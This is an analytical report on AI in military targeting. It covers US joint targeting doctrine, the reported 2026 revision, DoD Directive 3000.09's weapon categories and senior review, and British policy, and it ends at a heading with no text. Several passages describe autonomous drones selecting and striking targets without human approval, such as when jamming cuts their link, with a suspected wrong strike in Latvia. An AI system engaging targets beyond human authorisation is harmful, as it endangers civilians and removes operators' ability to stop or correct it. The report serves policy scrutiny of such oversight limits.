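# AI in military targeting: human judgement, delegation and whether limits can be enforced

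## How a military target is chosen, and where AI enters

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or some other means to it, and check the result. Analysts study images and intercepted signals, planners compare weapons, lawyers read the plan, and a commander approves it, sometimes days before anyone fires. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now pick vehicles out of aerial images, propose targets in order of priority and, in some weapons, start an attack after a person has switched the weapon on. Governments, armed forces, campaigners and the firms that supply the software disagree over how much of the process people may hand over to AI, and whether any limit would hold in a war.

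The United States has published a detailed account of how it chooses targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the American doctrine for joint targeting, in which the army, navy, air force and other services work as one force. Doctrine is official guidance on how forces operate, not law or an order to strike. Commanders follow this one unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The Pentagon revised it in September 2024 and again in April 2026. Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 that the April revision added a chapter that foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring. Neither revision is public, so this section uses the 2018 edition. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016) has a comparable phased cycle.

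### The six phases

The American definition of a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. It can be a building, a piece of equipment, a person, an organisation or something intangible. The targeting cycle, which runs from setting aims to carrying out strikes and then back to the aims, has six phases that often overlap.

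Targeting starts with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation, who sets objectives and priorities and specifies how the force must identify a target. The commander also determines which later decisions subordinates may make on their own, so delegation is an ordinary part of targeting even without AI.

In the second phase, target development, analysts study an enemy system as a whole before examining its parts as possible targets. For air defences, they would map the radars, missile sites, command posts and fuel supplies, work out which of these the others depend on and how quickly the enemy could repair them, and then build an electronic folder on each candidate. Two checks follow. In vetting, the intelligence agencies check whether the information about a target is accurate. Validation establishes whether the target fits the commander's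 guidance and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may also serve civilians, because the agencies could not vet everything. The commander keeps the authority to attack even if the agencies express doubt. Validated targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if special conditions apply. A separate no-strike list holds places that the law or the commander's rules protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

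In the third phase, specialists match weapons to targets, which is called weaponeering, and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. In the fourth, the commander approves, rejects or changes a single ranked list of targets, and the air, land and sea commanders assign forces to them. In the fifth, units plan and carry out the missions. In the sixth, analysts assess what the attacks achieved, and their findings shape the next round.

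The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners know about in advance. Some of these have a scheduled time of attack, while others stay on call until somebody finds them. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become worth attacking, too late for the current plan, usually within the current 24-hour period. The staff work quickly through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same general standards of care apply, though the staff may know much less about the target when they strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete all six steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process. AI has the most to offer in dynamic targeting because that is where time is shortest.

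Three rules of the law of war apply however the target was found. Distinction allows a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Forces must also follow rules of engagement, which are directives from a military authority on when, and within what limits, they may start or continue fighting. These directives can forbid what the law would permit.

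### One radar vehicle, from detection to assessment

In an invented air campaign, the joint force commander has made air-defence radars a high priority. A truck carrying one stops beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. Nobody expected it there, so the staff must use dynamic targeting. American doctrine gives many of the tasks that follow to staff sections rather than named posts, so the particular people described below are also invented. At each step, software could sort data for a person, make a recommendation, decide, or act.

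Detection comes first. A surveillance drone records the truck along with several hundred other vehicles, and an intelligence analyst decides whether to examine it more closely now, leave it for the slower deliberate process, or drop it. AI is well suited to sorting this footage because it can go through every frame and flag the few that resemble military equipment faster than any team of analysts could. But an analyst who opens only the flagged frames won't see the second radar that the software missed.

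The analyst then needs a positive identification, which means concluding from observable characteristics, such as the truck's shape and radar emissions, that the object is what it appears to be. The force also needs the truck's exact location and some idea of how long it will stay there. Software could match the emissions against a library and recommend an identification. Under the revised doctrine, AI would also compare data from several platforms to corroborate what each has collected, according to Bloomberg News. That would help, but agreement between a drone and a satellite is weaker evidence if the same recognition model has processed both images, because it can make the same mistake on each.

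An operations officer validates the target by checking the truck against the commander's guidance, the law, the rules of engagement and the restricted and no-strike lists. Only the joint force commander may validate the radar as a time-sensitive target, one urgent enough to pull aircraft off other missions. A computer can easily look up coordinates in a list and recommend that the officer proceed or stop. Bloomberg News reported that some targeting experts hope for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a human reviewing any anomaly. Such a check might show that the warehouse became a clinic last year, but it would fail if the public map were as out of date as the military one.

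Next, an analyst estimates the harm to civilians. The syllabus for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's qualification course in this work (2026) allots five days, or about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises. In the radar case, the estimate depends almost entirely on how solid the warehouse is, what time the weapon would land and whether anyone sleeps inside. If the warehouse is on the no-strike list and the blast would reach it, the staff must first ask to have it removed from the list. Automated weaponeering programs already do part of this work. They take data on weapons and delivery and return the pairings that need the least force.

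This estimate helps determine who decides whether the strike goes ahead, though the analyst who prepares it does not make that decision. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria set for the region, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. If a model wrongly treated the warehouse as empty, an officer in the field could make a decision that should have gone to one of them.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law. The radar is a military objective by its nature. The warehouse is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage, for example because the enemy stores missiles in it. AI could retrieve the relevant rules for the lawyer or recommend an answer, but whether it could ever make the legal judgement itself is disputed. The commander can decide against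 the lawyer's advice.

In this example, the commander has delegated approval to an officer in the air operations centre. AI could recommend the strike by ranking the radar above the day's other targets and proposing the nearest suitable aircraft. It could also make the decision, if the commander arranged for approval to follow automatically whenever certain conditions were met. American doctrine has a precedent for delegating this authority between people. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the command post with the best information and direct contact with the crews to have the authority to approve strikes.

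A pilot, or the remote operator of an armed drone, then carries out the strike. The crew keeps checking the target throughout and must break off if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. If a bus pulled in beside the radar, the radar would still be a military objective, but the balance between civilian harm and military advantage would change, and the crew would have to report the bus or hold fire. At this step, AI could release the weapon or steer it onto whatever matches the radar's signature.

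Afterwards analysts confirm the impact, judge whether the radar still works and assess the damage to the warehouse. They may recommend another attack, which a commander has to approve. Software could also compare images from before and after the strike and recommend another attack. If the truck turned out to be a mobile crane, the records from this step would also be much of the evidence available to an investigator.

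### Which step, and not only which machine

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff discuss automation only in this form, which they call "decision support technology". They encourage commanders to automate steps where they can, but warn against relying on the technology for targeting expertise. In their example, weather data that pass directly from one machine to another may reach a user who does not know whether a forecaster has checked them or whether they have expired.

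An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026. Autonomy and AI are separate properties. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator. (The official American categories are finer than this and come with their own policy.)

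Three further terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing is struck until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person monitoring it intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the system proceeds and nobody can intervene. The first two can look identical in an operations room, with the same officer at the same screen. But if the officer overseeing the radar strike leaves to answer a telephone, a system with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead and destroys the truck.

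These terms make sense only when applied to a particular step, because a force can have a person in the loop at approval and nobody in the loop at detection. If software screens 1,000 vehicles in a day and passes 20 to an analyst, and an officer later approves strikes on 15 of them, a person has authorised every strike. But the software alone ruled out the other 980 vehicles, and it may also have supplied the label "radar", the ranking and the description of the warehouse as unoccupied storage. A system that never fires can still determine who is struck, because the officer chooses among the options it leaves and relies on the information it provides.

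People may leave much less to an autonomous weapon than to the screening software. Suppose the staff have identified the radar themselves, found the warehouse empty, and sent a weapon that can attack only an emitting radar, inside one square kilometre, for ten minutes. The weapon makes the final selection, but people have already made most of the important choices. Sorting systems by whether they fire or only advise would subject this weapon to the stricter rules but exempt the screening software from them.

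Commanders have always depended on filters they do not inspect, and a tired junior analyst also discards images that deserved attention, so filtering is not in itself an abdication. But an analyst and a model are not equivalent filters. A superior can ask the analyst for reasons, and one analyst's bad habits affect only that analyst's share of the images, whereas a fault in a shared model affects everything it screens.

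### What it means for delegation to be governed

Armed forces and governments can easily announce limits on delegation, so the rest of this report uses "governed" in a fixed sense. A limit governs delegation if those who set it can state it precisely, someone can detect a breach, a person or body can be held to account for the breach, and breaking the limit has consequences. This is a working test that does not come from any treaty or manual, and a limit could pass it and still be too lax.

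In the radar case, the rule "humans must remain involved" is too vague, because an analyst glancing at a flagged image would satisfy it. A precise rule would be "No weapon release within 200 metres of a building without approval from a named officer who has seen the harm estimate." Detecting a breach would require a record of who approved what, when, and with which information on the screen. The attacking force holds that record, and an inspector at the strike site could not tell from the damage whether the officer had seen the estimate. Accountability requires that the officer, the commander and the supplier cannot each blame the others. The penalty might be a court martial, a cancelled contract or a sanction by other states.

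The American military has used one precise limit in some campaigns, a numerical cut-off for expected civilian casualties that restricted the strikes commanders could approve. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the cut-offs to Defense Daily as a way to force a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable. In the same report, the Defense Department said that its estimation process is rigorous and that it keeps the method up to date with analysis of weapons and strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding a strike solely by a numeric process or on casualty estimates alone.

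A numerical limit on expected civilian deaths is easy to state and, with decent records, easy to audit, unlike a commander's unrecorded sense of proportion. But an audit would check whether the estimate was within the limit, not whether it was accurate. If the software wrongly estimates that a warehouse is empty, a strike that kills the night shift still complies with the limit.

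## The 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine

The passages on AI that Bloomberg News quoted from the April 2026 revision in a report on 25 June 2026 contain no limit as precise as a casualty cut-off. There may be one elsewhere in the document, but it is unclassified and unpublished, and outsiders know its wording only from that report. Earlier editions went online, sometimes in response to a freedom-of-information request, but no copy of the April text or of the September 2024 edition seems to have surfaced since June. In August, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, still took its American definition of targeting from the 2018 edition.

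### What Bloomberg found

The passages on delegation are in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and tells commanders that they will need AI to keep the force's advantage.

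The same document says that forces must avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply any. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tool their force uses.

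The sentence on commanders is the firmest of these because it establishes who is responsible for a strike, but it sets no requirements for what that person must do beforehand. A commander could be responsible for the timing of an attack that software began while the commander was asleep. The warning about over-reliance is even weaker, because an inspector would have to decide how much reliance is too much before finding a breach.

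A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision followed a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future security environment. The spokesperson called the changes "significant" and named the chapter covering AI and a greater focus on reducing civilian harm as key updates. The new material on civilian harm came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The revision process must have begun well before the war in Iran, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the document reflects the war.

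A Pentagon official replied separately that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the revision, because the official was describing present systems, and the drafters also describe present practice as having a human in the loop. But the official made no promise about later systems and did not say which decisions are critical. It is also unclear what counts as selecting a target. The Financial Times reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) that American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, to help choose targets in Iran. If an officer picks a target from a list that software has drawn up, the Pentagon can fairly say that the officer selected it.

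### From approval to monitoring

An AI system could initiate an action without firing a weapon. For example, it might send a drone back for a second look, and a person might still have to approve any attack that followed. Bloomberg's quotations do not include a definition of "actions", so the drafters may have had some of these milder cases in mind. If the change applies to an engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against a particular target, it moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. A strike would then go ahead unless the supervisor stopped it, where previously it needed the supervisor's approval.

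The difference is small when the supervisor has plenty of time, but very large when she does not. In an invented example, one supervisor oversees twelve armed drones hunting for rocket launchers, and each drone proposes an engagement every two minutes. That gives her ten seconds for each proposal, but she needs a minute to check the image, the map and the no-strike list properly. In an hour, she therefore examines 60 of the 360 proposals and never reaches the other 300.

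Suppose also that one proposal in twenty is wrong, that the errors are spread evenly, and that she catches every error she examines. A proposal she has not examined lapses under approval but goes ahead under monitoring.

| In one hour | Approval | Monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proposals examined | 60 | 60 |
| Strikes on correct targets | 57 | 342 |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 0 | 15 |
| Correct proposals that lapse | 285 | 0 |

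The supervisor works equally hard in both columns, with equally good software. Under monitoring her force hits fifteen things it should not have hit. Under approval it lets 285 correct proposals lapse, and some of those launchers will go on to fire, perhaps at a town. Anyone who wants to keep approval has to accept that second cost openly. (Whether wars really demand this speed is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

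The table makes approval look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes that she refuses to hurry. If her superiors tell her to clear the queue, she has ten seconds per proposal and will approve things she has barely seen. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That danger also exists under approval.

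Even if every drone's pause before firing were extended to two minutes to allow a veto, the supervisor would still examine only one proposal in six, because they arrive six times faster than she can check them. Six supervisors could check them all, as could one if each drone proposed an engagement only every twelve minutes. A force could set a precise limit on the number of proposals per supervisor per hour, and compliance could be checked in the drones' logs. The passages Bloomberg quoted contain no such limit.

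Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its strikes on Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Ukraine's digital ministry says its DELTA battle-management system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, or one every 43 seconds. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, repeats the ministry's figure in a briefing. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. Each of these rates is for a whole force, not one person, and the Americans could draw on decades of data about Iran. The ten-second case becomes realistic only if a force adds software without adding supervisors, but saving staff is one of the reasons for buying the software.

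A supervisor may also be silent because the link to the drone is cut. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. If the link failed, a drone that needs approval would hold fire, but one that needs only monitoring would carry on unless its engineers had set it to stop when it lost contact, which would give up much of the military benefit. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia, and Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times of one theory in the Latvian military, that the drones had been aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. The theory is unconfirmed, but if it is right, a supervisor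 who had lost the link could not have intervened.

Monitoring is already used in air defence. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, within a narrow envelope and to parameters that people set in advance. Monitoring is workable there largely because the envelope is narrow. An object that approaches a warship at the speed of a missile is very probably a missile, whereas most trucks parked beside warehouses have no military role. The experience of air defence therefore supports monitoring where nearly everything that meets the parameters is a threat, but it provides little evidence about the wider range of targets that joint doctrine covers.

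### What doctrine can authorise

Whether the revision permits any of this depends on how doctrine ranks against the other rules. If a commander wanted the twelve drones to fire unless stopped, the rules at six levels would all have to permit it.

The law of war takes precedence over the doctrine and applies whether a person or a machine starts an attack. No edition of the doctrine can legalise a strike on a clinic or excuse a commander from taking feasible precautions. But the law leaves much open. Tollast and colleagues note that it is insufficient on its own, partly because forces also operate outside wars, so governments add policy on who and what their forces may target.

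Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The drones would have to satisfy the version in force at the time, and an optimistic chapter in a targeting manual would not exempt them from it.

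Doctrine ranks below that, so it cannot waive a weapons review. It can guide staffs on how to plan for monitoring, for example by recommending how many drones one person should supervise and what that person's screen should show.

Rules of engagement apply to a particular operation. They could require a person to approve every strike, even if the drones were built to strike without approval, or they could allow monitoring in a stretch of desert and forbid it near towns. The commander's order then sets the details, for example by assigning twelve specific drones to one valley for the next six hours under a particular supervisor.

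The last level is the machine's settings, such as what the drone does when the timer runs out and which objects it may attack. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone looks for infantry and 47 categories of military equipment that people chose in advance, according to the Financial Times. Each level is supposed only to narrow what the levels above it allow, but a drone set to fire if nobody responds before the timer runs out will do so even if the rules of engagement forbid it. A lawful order therefore protects people only if a technician has entered it correctly.

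### Permission or forecast

Three points count against reading the revision as permission to delegate engagements to AI. Doctrine cannot grant such permission, the directive remained in force when the Joint Staff approved the revision, and the drafters put their boldest sentence in a chapter about the future and used the word "may". Bloomberg News described the document both as opening the way for AI to make critical decisions and as the most explicit indication yet of a Pentagon focus on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. The passages it quoted support the first description better than the second, because many of them call for human oversight.

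On a weak reading, the revision is a forecast. Forecasts by the Joint Staff shape what officers learn, what the services buy and what everyone expects.

The evidence on whether the revision led the Pentagon to buy more AI is mixed, because the spending began before the doctrine changed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become "AI-first" on 9 January 2026 and launched an acceleration strategy three days later, as The Nation (2026) reported. In March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, wrote in a memo that making Maven a program of record, a formal line in the Pentagon's plans, would give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By then every American regional command was using the system. The revision followed in April and seems more like a response to earlier purchases than their cause, though it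 may well help to justify later ones.

Its effect on training and expectations is probably larger, though harder to measure. Staff officers plan according to joint doctrine. An officer who in 2028 proposes rules of engagement under which drones fire unless stopped can cite an official text that anticipated them, and a lawyer who objects will have to argue against what that text anticipated. The weak reading is the better account of what the document authorises, but it is not reassuring. If the updated directive is permissive and the rules of engagement for some future operation do not address approval, a forecast would be enough to make monitoring normal practice without anyone having decided that it should be.

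### The British comparison

Britain's policy is easier to examine because it is published, but its wording is open to interpretation. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 document "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The ministry's JSP 936, published in November 2024, uses a different phrase, "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied standards by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

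At the end of May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He also said that some British missiles already fly out, identify targets and strike them, and insisted that his views were consistent with existing policy. In February the government had begun reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous defence systems.

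Carns was probably right about consistency, but that shows a problem with the policy. The 2022 wording does not state that a person must choose every target. It lets the ministry decide what each context requires, and a weapon counts as fully autonomous only if it falls short of that requirement. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions, although doing so could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and civilian protection. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness". There is a case for some flexibility, since a ship under missile attack and a drone above a town need different supervision. But the ministry could still publish which contexts require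 approval and which require only monitoring.

British practice sets a firmer limit at the level of the individual operation. Tollast and colleagues describe a Targeting and Effects Directive that defines an operation's targets and sets out who can take which decisions, alongside separate rules of engagement. Commanders can delegate many decisions, but some, on very sensitive targets, stay with ministers and senior officials. That limit ought to bind machines as well, so that software working under a colonel's authority cannot approve a strike that the colonel may not approve.

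Meanwhile, the UK Ministry of Defence, in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), allotted £1.8 billion to a Digital Targeting Web that will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services. The government committed to a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027, according to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. The army's Asgard system, which also uses AI to find targets, has a human in the loop for now. It could technically run without human oversight, according to a report in The i Paper quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, and insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. By October 2026 Britain's new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.

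## What “appropriate levels of human judgment” requires

The American counterpart to Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" is older and comes with a review procedure. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, including the armed services and regional commands, but not other agencies. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that this excludes the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

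### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its design lets the operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

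Supervised weapons are therefore a subset of autonomous ones. If the twelve drones in the previous section's example fired unless their supervisor stopped them, they would be autonomous weapons even if she never looked away from the screen. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses the target. A missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the seeker switches on.

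The category depends both on how a force intends to use the weapon and on what the weapon can do. Noah Tan gives an example in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A change of settings or procedure could turn a semi-autonomous weapon of this kind into an autonomous one. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without any approval the new use requires.

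### What the standard demands, and two misreadings

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement applies to design, a weapon can meet it even if an officer later exercises very little judgement. Other provisions cover the people who use the weapon. The services must certify that operators have the right training, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

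The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states, though many people have thought it does. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) notes that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on such weapons. Part of the confusion came from that version's ten-year lifespan, which is standard for Pentagon directives. Some leaders inside the department also mistakenly treated the review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

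The directive also does not require a human in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgement over the use of force means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who chooses the weapon, the area, the time and the kind of target could satisfy this even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, a Pentagon official promised that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which is more than the directive requires.

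The firmest requirement in the text is that a weapon complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. Engineers can test this. For example, a drone sent to search ten square kilometres for 20 minutes should not attack anything after that time. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intended a week-long hunt across a whole province would not breach this clause.

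### The senior review

A programme office with a new weapon must first check whether the directive covers it. The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms, cyber tools and munitions an operator guides manually. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, defended the cyber exclusion by saying that other policies already govern cyber systems.

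Four kinds of weapon are covered but exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on installations or platforms with people in them, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only materiel
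- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, to materiel

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, legal review and acquisition, and the programme should document why the exemption applies. Every other autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, unless an earlier approval covers it.

The first approval comes before formal development, which in a major programme begins at an acquisition stage called Milestone B. Earlier research doesn't need it. The reviewers are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement in the weapon's planned use, that the weapon will stay within its limits on time and area, and that the design and the plan for using the weapon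 account for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check the safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for realistic testing and for following the department's ethical principles on AI, and a preliminary legal review.

The second approval comes before the weapon is fielded for operational use. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official as a reviewer, and the reviewers now look for results instead of plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface and switch its functions on and off. The weapon also needs a full legal review and a system for detecting changes in the environment, data or use.

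The reviewers have no maximum error rate to apply. The directive calls for designers to "minimize" failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, but it does not define "acceptable".

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This matters for AI because a software update can change a weapon's behaviour without any change to the hardware. A working group of officials and officers can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or agency asks. The organisation that wants the weapon therefore makes the first judgement on whether a change is substantial.

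In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. A waiver removes the two approvals and their criteria, but the weapon must still meet the human-judgement standard, and the services still have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews. The officials who would have checked the weapon against the standard no longer have to. The text does not define urgency or put a time limit on a waiver, although Congress must now be told of each one, as a later section describes.

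Outsiders can't tell how strictly the reviewers apply the criteria. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2023 another spokesperson told reporters that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). Tan infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The directive's text can't establish this, because officials could approve such a weapon without announcing it.

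### What changed between 2012 and 2023

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account of the reissue, described the directive's core as unchanged. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, the ethical principles and the working group, but no major new limits on development. That is broadly right, though the directive did change in several substantive ways from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), as amended in 2017.

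| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt supervised defences | May not select humans; protect crewed sites and platforms | May select only materiel; may also protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose their link | Must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, not a type of target |
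| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Modifications that take a weapon outside the exemptions | Commanders must not make them without specific approval | Same rule for commanders; the review rules also cover modified weapons expressly |
| Legal review under a waiver | Expressly protected | No express protection in the waiver clause; separate duty remains |

Deleting the lost-link rule probably has less practical effect than it appears to, though it looks like the most serious deletion because jamming is common in Ukraine and is one suspected cause of the drone strike in Latvia. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it would need the senior review under the 2023 text anyway. The explicit rule would have helped with a drone that chose its own targets when jammed because of a design fault. That case now falls under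 the general duty to minimise failures, and the directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure.

Human Rights Watch objected to other changes in wording. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence", a weaker phrase that appears six times. The drafters also removed several references to "control". An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgement. The new definition of "unintended engagement" still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which makes the group's fear that it would cover only attacks on the wrong target, and leave out other harm to civilians, less convincing.

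### A munition that hunts for a type of target

In a hypothetical case, an operator launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. She tells it to destroy any rocket launcher of one model that it finds in a valley during the next 30 minutes. She has set the type, place and time, but the munition will select the individual launcher. Its manufacturer might argue that she has selected a "specific target group", which would make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt it from the senior review.

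The 2023 glossary rules that argument out. A specific target group must be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of target or a particular model of tank or aircraft does not qualify. The munition is therefore autonomous and needs both approvals. The manufacturer would have had a better case under the 2012 text, which left the term undefined.

If the operator had instead seen six launchers in a column and told the munition to attack any of them, it would have been semi-autonomous. She would have known the launchers were there and could have checked what was around them. In the valley, she doesn't know what launchers are there or what is around them. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a submission to the international talks on autonomous weapons, lists this kind of use, in which autonomous functions engage specific targets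 that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

The distinction is harder to apply when the group moves. Tan, in Just Security, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. He thinks it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks individually, and he wants the updated directive to specify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

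Under the existing glossary, the answer seems to depend on whether a sensor has followed each tank since the operator selected the formation. If one has, her choice still identifies those vehicles. If not, the drones can recognise only tanks of that model, including any that belong to another unit or that the enemy has abandoned. They are then selecting by type, which makes them autonomous. A smaller search area reduces the danger, but the drones are still autonomous. This is not explicit in the directive, so a programme office could argue that they are not autonomous and avoid the review. Requiring the weapon either to keep track of each selected vehicle or to prompt the operator again would remove that ambiguity.

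Classifying the munition as autonomous determines only who must review it. The reviewers would still have to decide whether choosing a model of launcher, a valley and a half-hour window amounts to appropriate judgement. They might accept it for an empty valley and reject it for one with a town, and the directive would support either decision.

### Software that never fires

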